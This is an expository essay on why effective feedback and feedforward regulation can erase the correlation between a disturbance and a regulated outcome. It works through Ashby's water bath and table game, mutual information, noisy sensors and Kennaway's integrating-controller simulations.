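# Why effective control can erase the correlation between disturbance and outcome

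## Regulators, disturbances and how dependence is measured

A regulator is anything that holds a quantity near a target while outside influences push it away. Examples include thermostats, automatic pilots and the mechanisms that keep body temperature steady. When a regulator works well, the quantity barely moves, whatever the influences do. Researchers usually test for an effect first by checking whether two things vary together. In the records of a well-regulated system, this test may find nothing, even though the influences act on the quantity all the time. The classic statement of this problem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

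In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby (1956) imagines choosing which of two thermostatically controlled water baths to buy. He tests each for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. Only the first record shows when heat or cold reached the water. He judges the second bath to be better and writes, "I decide this precisely because its record gives me no information". He applies the same test to an automatic pilot and an air-conditioned room. The plane's passengers should be unable to tell whether the air outside is gusty, and someone in the room with the blinds drawn should have no idea of the weather.

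The comparison needs similar disturbances because a bath that nobody disturbed would also give a flat record, even with a poor thermostat. *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a recent mathematical treatment, includes the comparison in its definition by counting a regulator as good only if the system's output is simpler to describe with the regulator on than with it off. A flat record under real disturbance also doesn't prove that anything is acting to keep it flat. Ashby describes a range of defences, from the tortoise's shell, which simply absorbs blows, to the fencer, who watches an opponent and parries. Both keep the tissues inside undamaged, but only the fencer has to gather information to do it.

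### The parts of a regulated system

Ashby's bath should stay between 36 and 37 °C. Five letters are enough to describe it:

- **D**, the disturbance, is any influence on the temperature other than the thermostat's own action: cold water poured in, a draught from an open door, a cold flask, a patch of sunlight. D can bundle many such influences together.
- **Y**, the outcome, is the temperature of the water.
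- **A**, the action, is the heat that the thermostat's heater delivers.
- **G**, the target, is the temperature wanted, say 36.5 °C. Engineers call it the reference or set point. The error is the difference between target and outcome, G − Y.
- **M**, the controller's memory, is whatever internal state it carries from one moment to the next. Suppose the heater switches on below 36 °C and off above 37 °C. Between the two limits its action depends on which limit the temperature crossed last, so M is a single stored bit. More elaborate controllers store a running sum of past errors.

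Ashby writes E for the outcome and R for the regulator and its moves; his D is the same D.

A feedforward controller measures the disturbance and acts before the outcome is affected. Ashby's example is a mouse that reacts to an approaching cat and reaches its hole before the cat strikes. A feedback controller measures the outcome and acts on the error. The water bath's thermostat works this way, since it cannot respond to a cold flask until the flask has begun to cool the water. One of the body's responses to thin air also works by feedback, because a long shortage of oxygen in the body triggers the increase in red blood cells.

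Richard Kennaway's *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) argues against what it calls a common naive idea, that all control is feedforward and the controller must detect the disturbance and work out the reply. Any disturbance that such a controller failed to sense would reach the outcome unopposed. The controller would also need a detailed model of how disturbances and actions affect the outcome, and every inaccuracy in the model would cause an error in the outcome. In one of Kennaway's systems, an error in measuring a disturbance would produce an error in the outcome that grows steadily with time. Kennaway concludes that no control is possible without sensing the controlled variable itself, and that sensing anything else is optional. This conclusion is sound for machines in an uncertain world but too strong as a universal statement, as Ashby's table game shows.

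### Correlation, entropy and mutual information

"No information" can be made exact in more than one way, and the choice changes the answer.

The familiar measure is the correlation coefficient. Take the covariance of D and Y, which is the average product of their deviations from their means, and divide it by both standard deviations:

r = cov(D, Y) / (σ_D σ_Y).

The Pearson correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a straight line fits the relation between two variables. It has two weaknesses that both appear under regulation.

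First, r can be zero even when Y depends heavily on D. For example, a bath with a badly tuned heater might receive a cold flask (D = −1), no flask (D = 0) or a hot flask (D = +1) with equal probability. The water ends up one degree too warm after a cold flask, because the heater overshoots, and also after a hot flask, because the heater cannot cool. The temperature above target, Y, is then D², and its covariance with D is zero because the hot and cold cases cancel. Y still depends on D, since the water is on target only when no flask went in.

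The second weakness appears when regulation is perfect. If Y never moves, σ_Y is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the correlation is undefined rather than zero.

Information theory avoids both problems. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, three equally likely values have log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, and a constant has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference:

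I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. It is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent. In the badly tuned bath, the uncertainty about D is initially 1.585 bits. Two times out of three the water is too warm, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the flask was hot or cold. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits, so I(D;Y) is 0.918 bits even though the correlation is zero. In the perfectly steady bath, I(D;Y) is zero.

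Ashby uses an example from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, to show why the subtraction is needed. A line carries 0s and 1s in equal numbers, and one symbol in a hundred arrives wrong. Shannon measures the information lost as the uncertainty about what was sent that remains after reading what arrived. For this line it is 0.081 bits per symbol, which leaves 0.919 of the original 1.000. The proportion of wrong symbols understates the loss. If someone cut the line and the recipient tossed a coin for each symbol, half the symbols would still be right, although no information had come through.

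For one important family of variables, correlation and mutual information amount to the same thing. Suppose D and Y are jointly Gaussian, so that each follows a bell curve and any relation between them is a straight line plus noise. Knowing D then shrinks the variance of Y from σ² to (1 − r²)σ². The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. The constant and σ² cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

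I(D;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − r²).

For two jointly Gaussian variables, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 0.007 bits of mutual information, 0.5 to 0.21, 0.9 to 1.20 and 0.99 to 2.83. Mutual information rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1, and it reaches one bit only at a correlation of about 0.87. Zero correlation implies independence for such variables, but not in general.

Entropy can also be used to score the regulator itself. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, an exposition of a later result by Roger Conant and Ashby, describes a good regulator as one that makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Since I(D;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|D), the information the outcome carries about the disturbance can never exceed the outcome's entropy, so a regulator that brings H(Y) close to zero does the same to I(D;Y). But low entropy alone doesn't make a regulator useful.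 A bath stuck at 20 °C would score perfectly even if that were the wrong temperature. Ashby therefore requires that the temperature stay within close limits and that the limits be the right ones.

Engineers more often ask how much the regulator has reduced the disturbance. One measure is the rejection ratio, the standard deviation of the disturbance divided by that of the error, with the disturbance expressed as the temperature change it would cause if the heater's output stayed fixed. If disturbances alone would change the water temperature with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the ratio is 50. The ratio measures the size of the remaining error but does not measure its dependence on the disturbance. Suppose the water temperature always changes by exactly one-fiftieth of what the disturbance would have caused unopposed. The ratio is again 50,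 but the correlation between D and Y is 1, and someone with a fine enough thermometer could recover the whole history of flasks and draughts. On a coarse chart, the same bath would look like Ashby's second bath, so whether the record gives "no information", as he put it, depends partly on how finely the buyer reads it.

### Ashby's table game

Ashby's smallest example of regulation avoids the question of resolution because its outcomes are letters rather than temperatures. Correlation is not defined for letters, so mutual information is used to measure dependence instead. Two players look at a table of letters. The first plays the disturbance and picks a row. The second plays the regulator, sees the row, and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and the regulator wins if it is *a*.

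| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D = 1** | b | a | c |
| **D = 2** | a | c | b |
| **D = 3** | c | b | a |

If each of the three rows occurs with probability one third, H(D) = 1.585 bits. When the regulator always plays α, rows 1, 2 and 3 produce the outcomes *b*, *a* and *c* respectively. Someone who sees only the outcome can always identify the row, so I(D;Y) is the full 1.585 bits. When the regulator instead plays the winning reply to each row (β to 1, α to 2, γ to 3), the outcome is always *a*. An observer then learns nothing about the row from the outcome, and I(D;Y) is zero.

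The dependence between disturbance and outcome can also be zero without any regulation. If the regulator ignores the row and draws its column at random, the outcome is equally likely to be *a*, *b* or *c* whatever the row, because every row contains each letter once.

| Regulator's play | H(Y) in bits | I(D;Y) in bits | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| always α | 1.585 | 1.585 | one third |
| a random column | 1.585 | 0 | one third |
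| the winning reply | 0 | 0 | all |

Independence between disturbance and outcome is therefore not in itself a sign of good control, since the random player produces it by masking the disturbance with noise and the winning player by cancelling the disturbance. H(Y) distinguishes the two cases. The players' moves would too, because the winner's moves follow the rows exactly, as Ashby's law of requisite variety requires.

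The winning player is also the exception to Kennaway's rule. The player controls the outcome perfectly by pure feedforward, choosing each reply from the row alone without needing to look at the outcome. This works because the player sees the disturbance without error and knows the table exactly. If the player misread a row or the table were misprinted, the player would have no way to notice the resulting losses, which is the weakness Kennaway describes.

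The outcome does not have to be steady either. The same table lets the regulator force *b* or *c* as easily as *a*. Ashby supposes that someone else sets the target and calls for the sequence *a, b, a, c, c, a*. A perfect regulator produces that sequence whatever rows come up. Y now varies, but if the target is chosen independently of the rows, all of that variation is information about G and none of it is about D.

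### Two claims called the regulator paradox

The name "regulator paradox" covers two different claims.

Ashby's concerns an outside observer. The better a regulator works, the less an observer can learn about the disturbances by watching the outcome.

The other, from the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg and the anthropologist Daniela Weinberg, concerns the regulator. A regulator's task is to remove variation, but that variation is its best evidence of how well it is working. So the better it does its job, "the less information it gets about how to improve".

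*Gerald M. Weinberg Quotes*, on the website Today in Science History, gives the Weinbergs' wording from their 1979 book on the design of stable systems. *Active Regulation*, a later edition of part of that book, introduces the "Fundamental Regulator Paradox" at the start of a chapter called "When the Model Fails". This placement suggests that the danger they saw was that a regulator may be slow to detect that its model of the world is out of date.

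Ashby put the first claim more grandly in his journals, writing that "the business of living things is the destruction of information" (quoted in Harish (2020), *Destruction of Information/The Performance Paradox*). The information is destroyed only in the outcome, not in the system as a whole. In the table game, the winning regulator removes every trace of the row from the outcome, but anyone who can see which column it played can immediately tell which row was chosen.

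The winning player in the table game sees every disturbance as it arrives, yet hides it completely from someone who watches only the outcomes. It is much harder for a regulator that works by feedback alone to do both, because the outcome is its only source of information about the disturbance. Ashby noticed that the more nearly constant such a regulator keeps the outcome, the more it blocks the channel that supplies its own information.

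## When the outcome stops depending on the disturbance

The simplest regulated system is a single sum. A disturbance arrives, the controller acts once, and the two effects add:

Y = D + A.

In the water bath, D is again the temperature change that the disturbances would cause on their own, A is the change that the heater adds, and Y is their sum. All three are deviations, so the target is zero unless it moves. Let D have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The one-step sum leaves out the memory and delay of a real loop, which alter correlations over time, but it is enough to show when Y stops depending on D and when the dependence only shrinks.

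### Three ways to reach zero

The most direct way to make the outcome independent of the disturbance is to cancel the disturbance exactly. If A = −D, then Y is always zero, just as the winning player in Ashby's table game always produces the same letter.

Y can also vary and still be independent of D, if its variation comes from another source. Suppose the controller measures D with an error N and cancels the whole reading, so that A = −(D + N). Then Y = D + A = −N, and the temperature varies only with the sensor's error. If N is independent of D, so is Y, even if N is so large that the temperature varies more than it would without the regulator. Touchette and Lloyd obtain this result in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* for a proportional controller, whose action is proportional to its estimate of how far the system is off target.

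The noise in this example has to reach the water through the heater, because an unexpected draught is part of D even if it is random. Ashby treats noise in his table the same way, redrawing the boundary to make it another component of the disturbance. Observers who measure only some of those components may find Y independent of them, even though it still depends on the others.

The remaining possibility is that the target moves. If A = G − D, then Y = G, and Y is independent of D whenever G is. *When causation does not imply correlation* includes a simulation in which the target and the disturbance vary independently and by equal amounts. The outcome has a correlation of 0.998 with the target and −0.03 with the disturbance. Ashby gives the example of a searchlight that follows an aircraft. Its angle to the ground varies widely while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. An observer who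 knows the target can subtract it from the outcome and find the quantity that stays steady, but one who doesn't know that the target is moving sees only unexplained variation and may call it noise. Ashby treats noise as relative to the recipient. If a wire carries both a conversation and the irregular signal of a cathode, the conversation is noise to an engineer who wants to measure the cathode.

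Because temperatures add, noise alone cannot hide the disturbance here the way the random column did in the table game. If the heater ignores D and adds independent noise W, then cov(D, Y) = var D, which is never zero. Even noise with ten times the standard deviation of the disturbance leaves a correlation of 0.10.

### Good control with full dependence

The bath that let through exactly one-fiftieth of every disturbance was steady, yet its correlation with the disturbance was 1. Kennaway's example of a passive equilibrium, a ball in a bowl, behaves in the same way. Push the ball with a steady force and it settles a little way up the side, at a distance proportional to the force. A steeper bowl shortens the distance, and nailing the ball down shortens it much further, but the proportionality survives. Let the bowl be steep enough that

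Y = 0.01 D

exactly. The rejection ratio is 100, and the correlation between D and Y is still 1. An active controller can do this too: a heater that settles at A = −99Y also produces Y = D/100.

The reason is that correlation ignores scale. Multiplying a variable by any positive constant leaves its correlations unchanged, so a regulator that only shrinks the effect of D cannot lower the correlation. Something unrelated to D has to make up part of what remains. Suppose the heater flickers and adds independent Gaussian noise W with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and let D be Gaussian too. The correlation between D and Y = 0.01D + W is

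0.01 / √(0.01² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.10,

which corresponds to 0.007 bits. With the same flicker and no control, Y = D + W, the correlation is 0.995, and Y carries 3.3 bits about D.

If c is the fraction of the disturbance that gets through, the general formula is

I(D;Y) = ½ log₂(1 + c² var D / var W).

Regulation lowers c, and how low c must go to make a noticeable difference depends on the noise. Once the surviving part of the disturbance is much smaller than the noise, halving c cuts the information the outcome carries about the disturbance to about a quarter.

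The flicker that lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.10 also made the control worse, raising the standard deviation of the water temperature from 0.01 °C to 0.10 °C.

The noise may also sit in the observer's thermometer rather than in the water, and the formula is then the same. Rounding has a similar effect. When Y is exactly 0.01D on a continuous scale, the mutual information is infinite. Touchette and Lloyd avoid such infinities by dividing the scale into cells of a chosen width, which makes the entropies finite. For the bath with Y = 0.01D, the width of the cell decides nearly everything:

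| Thermometer reads to the nearest | Information about D, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | about 0.00001 |
| 0.01 °C | 2.1 |
| 0.001 °C | 5.4 |

The coarsest thermometer almost always shows zero, because Y reaches 0.05 °C only when D is five standard deviations from its mean. Each extra decimal place adds about 3.3 bits, although the water behaves the same way in all three cases.

The temperatures people experience also show that an outcome can vary less than the disturbance and still be strongly correlated with it. In *Modelling personal temperature exposure using household and outdoor temperature and questionnaire data*, Xia, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave portable sensors to 477 adults in three areas of China and measured the temperature around them, in their homes and outdoors. In summer, the standard deviation was 6.4 °C for outdoor temperatures and only 3.8 °C for personal temperatures,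 yet the rank correlations between personal, household and outdoor temperatures, which compare the order of the values rather than the values themselves, were 0.86 to 0.92. In winter, the standard deviations were nearly equal, at 4.2 °C outdoors and 4.0 °C for personal temperature, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.30. The correlation was therefore stronger in the season when personal temperatures varied much less than outdoor ones. A likely explanation is that households heated their rooms to different temperatures in winter, which added variation that had little to do with the weather. Heating-related factors did help to predict personal temperature in that season. The figures compare people in different places, so they do not show how well any one household controlled its own temperature.

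Other studies of homes also find weak correlations where people heat or cool. The review *Impacts of indoor high temperature on cardiovascular health among community-dwelling adults* cites work by Saeki and colleagues in which the correlation between indoor and outdoor temperature was 0.28 in winter and 0.84 in spring and autumn. In *Indoor heat exposure in Baltimore*, Waugh, He and colleagues (2020) measured summer temperatures in 145 low-income households. They found essentially no relation between indoor and outdoor temperature in the homes with air conditioning, and a correlation of 0.36 in those without. The air-conditioned homes could produce a similar result even if people set their machines to different temperatures or ran them at different hours, because the pooled records would then contain many target temperatures.

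### A regulator with a noisy sensor

A regulator that measures the disturbance imperfectly has to decide how far to trust its reading. Suppose a sensor in the bath's inlet pipe estimates how much the incoming water will shift the temperature. Its reading is S = D + N, where N is independent of D and has variance 0.25, against a variance of 1 for D. The heater responds with A = −kS. The gain k sets the strength of the response: at k = 0 the heater ignores the sensor, and at k = 1 it cancels the reading in full. The outcome is

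Y = (1 − k)D − kN,

and its variance is

var Y = (1 − k)² + 0.25k².

Raising k removes more of the disturbance and lets in more of the sensor's noise. The covariance of D and Y is simply 1 − k. If both D and N are Gaussian, the results for several gains are:

| Gain k | var Y | Correlation of Y with D | I(D;Y) in bits | Correlation of Y with the reading S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | unlimited | 0.894 |
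| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.737 | 0.447 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.447 | 0.161 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.447 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | −0.316 | 0.076 | −0.707 |

At k = 1, Y does not depend on D, because Y is the sensor's error with its sign reversed. But control is best at k = 0.8, where the variance of Y is smallest. There, Y still has a correlation of 0.447 with D and carries 0.161 bits about it. A designer who tuned the heater until Y no longer depended on D would get a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.20.

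Gains of 0.6 and 1 give equally good control, with a variance of 0.25 each. The outcome's correlation with the disturbance is 0.8 at a gain of 0.6 and zero at a gain of 1, so these correlations can't be used to compare how steady the two baths are.

The best gain is below 1 because one-fifth of the reading's variance is noise. When the sensor reads a shift of 1 °C, the best estimate of the true shift is 0.8 °C, and cancelling more than that usually overshoots. Touchette and Lloyd give the general formula k = P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the disturbance and N here is the variance of the noise. As the sensor improves, the best gain approaches 1 and the leftover correlation approaches zero. If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the best gain is 0.99, and Y is almost exactly the same mixture of 0.01D and noise as with the flickering heater, with the same correlation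 of 0.10.

Above k = 1, the correlation changes sign. The heater overcorrects, so cold incoming water makes the bath slightly too warm. An overactive air conditioner would make a room coolest on the hottest days. Xia and colleagues cite a comparison across 22 countries in which the rank correlation between indoor and outdoor temperature was 0.55 when it was 11.5 °C or warmer outside and −0.12 when it was colder. The negative correlation could come from overheating in cold weather, or from colder places tending to have better-heated buildings.

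### What the best regulator removes

At the best gain, Y is uncorrelated with the sensor's reading, S. If the two were still correlated, the controller could use S to predict part of its remaining error and cancel it, so the gain would not be the best. At k = 1, for example, the covariance of Y and S is −0.25. Changing the action by the right multiple of S reduces the variance of Y by cov(Y, S)²/var S = 0.0625/1.25 = 0.05, from 0.25 to 0.20. This change is equivalent to lowering the gain to 0.8, where the covariance is zero.

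This is the orthogonality principle in estimation theory. The best estimate of an unknown quantity is the one with the least mean squared error, and its error is uncorrelated with the estimate. *Real-time optimal quantum control for atomic magnetometers with decoherence* (2025) proves this while deriving an optimal controller. In the bath, the best action is minus the best estimate of D. The disturbance left in the water is the error of that estimate, so it is also uncorrelated with the action.

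Rowe and Yetman apply the same reasoning to economic policy in *Identifying Policy-makers' Objectives* (2000). If policy-makers understand the economy correctly and minimise the variance of an outcome around its target, the remaining deviations are uncorrelated with everything they knew when they acted, including the setting of their own instrument. *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (2019) derives a lower limit on the error in feedback loops that run over time. A controller can reach this limit only if the error contains no information about earlier disturbances.

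None of these results makes the outcome independent of the disturbance. A regulator can remove only the part of D that its measurements capture, and the rest stays in Y. A proportional controller from Touchette and Lloyd's paper is an example. Suppose the disturbance is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 10 °C, and the sensor reports only which one-degree interval it fell in. The controller subtracts the midpoint of that interval. The outcome is then equally likely to be anywhere within half a degree of the target, whichever interval the sensor reported, so it is independent of both the reading and the action. Yet D determines Y exactly, because Y is the difference between D and the midpoint of its interval, which the sensor could not resolve. An observer who measured Y with a finer thermometer could narrow D down to ten possible values, one in each interval.

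If the error and the reading are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, they are also independent. For other distributions, the best regulator makes the average error zero for every reading, but the typical size of the error may still vary with the reading. For example, a sensor that works badly in hot weather could leave larger errors on days when it reports heat, even if the regulator takes the best possible action each day.

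Touchette and Lloyd test a controller's efficiency by whether the outcome is independent of the controller's state. If every available action would change the entropy by the same amount, the outcome is independent exactly when the controller uses all the information it gathers to reduce the outcome's entropy. The noisy heater fails this test at k = 1. Its reading holds 1.161 bits about the disturbance, but the outcome's entropy falls by only 1 bit. The missing 0.161 bits are the information that Y still shares with the reading.

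Could a better design make Y uncorrelated with both the disturbance and the action? In the additive bath it could not, unless Y were constant. Because Y is the sum of D and A,

var Y = cov(Y, D) + cov(Y, A).

If both covariances are zero, the outcome's variance is also zero. So if the outcome still varies, it must correlate with the disturbance, the action or both. At k = 1 it correlates only with the action, and at k = 0.8 it correlates only with the disturbance.

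The restriction comes from addition and does not hold for every regulator. In another of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, the system is a single bit that should be 0, and the controller flips it whenever a sensor reads 1. If the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1 and the sensor sometimes misreads it, the outcome is 1 exactly when the sensor was wrong. Neither the starting bit nor the reading alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it.

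### The size of the remaining correlation

When the outcome is uncorrelated with the action, two standard deviations are enough to find its correlation with the disturbance. Start from Y = D + A, so that D = Y − A, and suppose cov(Y, A) = 0. Then

cov(D, Y) = cov(Y − A, Y) = var Y.

Dividing by both standard deviations gives

corr(D, Y) = sd(Y) / sd(D).

With a constant target, the correlation between disturbance and outcome is one divided by the rejection ratio. A regulator that reduces the disturbance's effect fiftyfold leaves a correlation of 0.02, and one that reduces it a hundredfold leaves 0.01.

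The same premise fixes the correlation between the disturbance and the action. Since cov(D, A) = −var A,

corr(D, A) = −sd(A) / sd(D).

And because Y and A are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of D. Dividing that sum by var D gives

corr(D, Y)² + corr(D, A)² = 1.

As the correlation between the outcome and the disturbance shrinks towards zero, the correlation between the action and the disturbance approaches −1. The noisy heater at its best gain fits the formula. Its correlations with the disturbance are 0.447 for the outcome and −0.894 for the action, and their squares, 0.2 and 0.8, sum to 1.

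Kennaway's first simulation tests this on a different kind of system. Its feedback controller adjusts its action in proportion to a running sum of past errors and never measures the disturbance. The correlation between action and outcome was 0.002, so the premise that they are uncorrelated holds almost exactly. The rejection ratio was 23.2, so the predicted correlations are 1/23.2 = 0.043 between disturbance and outcome and −0.999 between disturbance and action. *When causation does not imply correlation* reports the same values.

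Kennaway treats the 0.043 as indistinguishable from zero. Independently generated pairs of waveforms this slow gave correlations that scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.023, so he sets the threshold for significance at about 0.05. His treatment is fair for a single record, but the identity implies that the value is a real, small correlation whose size depends on the quality of control. Kennaway's repeated runs support this reading, since the numbers changed only in the third decimal place. With n independent observations, a correlation has to exceed roughly 2/√n to stand out from chance. An observer would thus need about 2,200 observations to detect the effect of the disturbance at a rejection ratio of 23.2, and 40,000 at a ratio of 100.

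The formula fails when the outcome and the action are correlated. For the ball in the steep bowl, it would predict 0.01, but the true correlation is 1 because the restoring force is proportional to the displacement. For the noisy heater at k = 1, it would predict 0.5, but the true value is zero. A moving target also makes the action and the outcome correlated, because the action helps move the outcome with the target. In Kennaway's simulation with a moving target, their correlation was 0.72.

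Measuring only part of the disturbance causes a different difficulty. Anyone who knew D and A exactly could add them to recover Y, however good the control. Kennaway splits the disturbance into a measured part with 90 per cent of the variance and an unmeasured part with the other 10 per cent. The sum of the action and the measured part has a correlation of only 0.13 with the outcome. Its correlation with the unmeasured part is −0.99, because the controller cancels that part too, and the part's standard deviation of 0.318 is about seven times the outcome's 0.046.

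## What a feedback loop does to correlations over time

A real thermostat heats, reads the thermometer, adjusts the heating and reads again, so its action at any moment depends on errors it made earlier. The sum Y = D + A still holds at every instant, but the action now has a history. In the simplest loop of this kind, the action changes at a rate proportional to the error:

dA/dt = k(G − Y),  Y = A + D.

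The constant k is the gain. While the water is too cold, the heating keeps rising, and the heating stops changing only when the error reaches zero. Engineers call this an integrating controller, because its action is k times the running total of past errors.

Suppose the target is zero and the disturbance jumps by 1 °C. The outcome also jumps by 1 °C, then decays as e^(−kt). With a gain k of 100 per second, 37 per cent of the jump remains after a hundredth of a second and less than 1 per cent after five hundredths. No water bath is that fast, but the correlations depend only on the ratio between the loop's speed and the disturbance's speed. A loop that removes most of a jump in a hundredth of a second, against a disturbance that changes over a second, gives the same correlations as one that takes 36 seconds against weather that changes over an hour.

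### Strong correlations where there is no direct link

The first simulation in *When causation does not imply correlation* uses this loop with a gain of 100 and a target of zero. The disturbance is a smooth random waveform with a standard deviation of 1, whose values a second or more apart are uncorrelated. A run lasts 1,000 seconds, in a million steps. This is the run with a rejection ratio of 23.2, and its correlations can now be set beside the causal links:

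| Pair | Correlation | Direct causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Action and outcome | 0.002 | yes, in both directions |
| Disturbance and outcome | 0.043 | yes |
| Disturbance and action | −0.999 | no, only through the outcome |

The disturbance can affect the action only through the outcome, yet the outcome has no useful correlation with either. Someone who drew a causal diagram by joining the strongly correlated variables would draw an arrow directly from the disturbance to the action, which doesn't exist, and would miss the real arrows from disturbance to outcome, from outcome to action, and from action back to outcome.

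Neighbouring readings of such a smooth signal are nearly identical, so the million readings are equivalent to only about 1,900 independent ones, judging by the scatter of 0.023 between unrelated waveforms.

### Why the outcome follows the rate of change

Differentiating Y = A + D, with the target at zero, gives

dY/dt = dD/dt − kY.

The changing disturbance pushes the outcome away from its target, and the controller pulls it back at a rate of kY. If the disturbance changes slowly compared with the loop, the push and the pull nearly balance, so that

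Y ≈ (dD/dt) / k.

The outcome therefore follows the disturbance's rate of change, on a much smaller scale. A large but steady disturbance leaves no error, whereas the ball in the bowl stays displaced for as long as the force lasts. In the simulation, the outcome's standard deviation was 1/23.2, or 0.043, so the disturbance must typically have been changing at around 4.3 units per second.

A signal that stays within bounds doesn't correlate with its own rate of change. The tide is an example. The sea passes through any given level as often on the way up as on the way down, so knowing the level is no help in guessing whether the water is rising. The proof takes a few lines. Let x be a signal that varies from time a to time b and ends where it began. Its average rate of change is zero, since its total change is zero. After subtracting the mean of x, the covariance of x with its rate of change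 is

1/(b − a) ∫ x (dx/dt) dt = [x(b)² − x(a)²] / 2(b − a) = 0.

If the signal ends at a different value but stays within bounds, the numerator stays bounded while the denominator grows with the length of the record. The covariance between the signal and its rate of change therefore tends to zero, and so does the correlation, provided that the signal keeps varying. Without bounds, the correlation need not tend to zero. For example, the exponential e^t equals its own rate of change, so the correlation between the two is 1 over any interval.

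Kennaway illustrates the theorem with a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate at which the voltage changes. A power supply can set either the voltage or the current, and whichever it sets causes the other. The correlation between the two is zero in both cases, even though there is no second causal connection to cancel the first.

### One zero is exact and the other is not

The theorem applies to the action and the outcome because dA/dt = −kY, which makes the outcome a constant multiple of the action's rate of change. The two are therefore uncorrelated in the long run, whatever the disturbance and the gain, as long as the action stays within bounds. The simulation's correlation of 0.002 is about what its finite time step would produce. If the controller updates its action every thousandth of a second, as the simplest program would, the expected correlation is (k × 0.001/2)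 × sd(Y)/sd(A), which is 0.002.

The correlation between the disturbance and the outcome changes with the gain, because it is one divided by the rejection ratio, as the earlier calculation from Kennaway's figures showed. The abstract of the 2020 publication of *When causation does not imply correlation* calls the patterns robust, in that they stay unchanged when the parameters vary, but that description does not fit this correlation.

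The slight correlation between disturbance and outcome comes from the loop's small delay in responding. The outcome reflects the disturbance's rate of change about 1/k seconds ago, here a hundredth of a second. Since then the disturbance has moved a little further in the same direction. So when the outcome is above target, the disturbance is on average slightly higher than usual.

The outcome's standard deviation and this correlation are both roughly inversely proportional to the gain. The correlation would be about 0.09 at a gain of 50, 0.02 at a gain of 200 and 0.004 at a gain of 1,000. Kennaway also argues, correctly, that longer runs would not reveal stronger correlations, but they would make the existing one easier to tell from chance. A run four times as long would halve the scatter in correlations between unrelated waveforms to about 0.012, and 0.043 would then stand out clearly. More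 data could never make the correlation between the action and the outcome distinguishable from chance.

### Moving targets, hidden disturbances and slow loops

In the second simulation the target also varies, independently of the disturbance and by the same amount. The action has to supply the difference between them, so it is close to G − D and should have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the target and −0.71 with the disturbance. The simulation gave 0.717 and −0.718. The action's correlation with the error was −0.002, although only the error drives the action. The derivative theorem applies here too, because the error is always the action's rate of change divided by k.

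The outcome's correlation of −0.03 with the disturbance in that run was almost entirely due to chance, because the outcome followed the target, which happened to correlate with the disturbance at −0.032. The target now supplies nearly all of the outcome's variance, so the disturbance itself contributes only about 0.002 to the correlation. An observer who didn't know the target would need over a million independent observations to detect that contribution.

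In the third simulation, the experimenter can measure only a part of the disturbance that accounts for 90 per cent of its variance. The action's correlations were −0.947 with the measured part and −0.311 with the rest, close in size to the square roots of their shares of the variance. The outcome's correlations with the same two parts were 0.042 and 0.011. The sum of the action and the measured disturbance was a poor guide to the outcome. Better control would make it a worse guide, because doubling the gain would halve the outcome's swings but leave the unmeasured disturbance as large as before.

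The fourth simulation moves the integration from the controller to the environment. In a water tank with a float valve, for example, the valve sets the inflow in proportion to the error in the water level, and the tank adds up the flows. A variable leak would disturb the flow, while a block that someone raises and lowers in the water would disturb the level directly. When the simulation included both kinds of disturbance, the action's correlation was −0.527 with the flow disturbance and only −0.031 with the level disturbance.

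The controller counteracts both, but to hold the level against the block, the valve must reduce the inflow only while the block is going down. Once the block is still, the inflow returns to whatever the leak requires. The action therefore follows the block's speed, which is uncorrelated with its position. So whether the action mirrors the disturbance almost perfectly, as it did in the first simulation, depends on where the integration takes place. In the tank, a disturbance can be uncorrelated with both the outcome and the action even though the controller opposes it successfully.

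All these loops were much faster than their disturbances. Kennaway's fifth example reverses this. Its gain is 1, so the loop takes about a second to settle, while the disturbances change over a tenth of a second. The controller has barely begun to respond to one push when the next arrives. In the integrating loop with a fixed target, the outcome is then nearly the same as the disturbance, and by the rejection-ratio formula their correlation must be close to 1. The correlation between action and outcome is still zero, because the derivative theorem holds at any loop speed. A zero correlation between action and outcome is therefore a sign that the controller integrates its errors, but not evidence that it works well.

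### A single reading and a full record

The correlations so far compare readings taken at the same moment. In the first simulation, one reading of the outcome carries about 0.001 bits about the disturbance at that moment, taking both as Gaussian. The full record carries far more. An observer who knows the loop can compute how the action changed by adding up the outcomes, and then subtract that change from the change in the outcome:

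D(t) − D(0) = Y(t) − Y(0) + k ∫ Y ds,

where the integral runs from 0 to t. With a continuous, noiseless record, this recovers every change in the disturbance exactly. Only the starting level remains unknown, and knowing the controller's initial action would supply that too. Ashby's buyer, who saw no information in the flat record of the better water bath, was right about a coarse chart. A sufficiently fine one from an integrating thermostat would contain the whole day's disturbances, scaled down and in the form of their rates of change.

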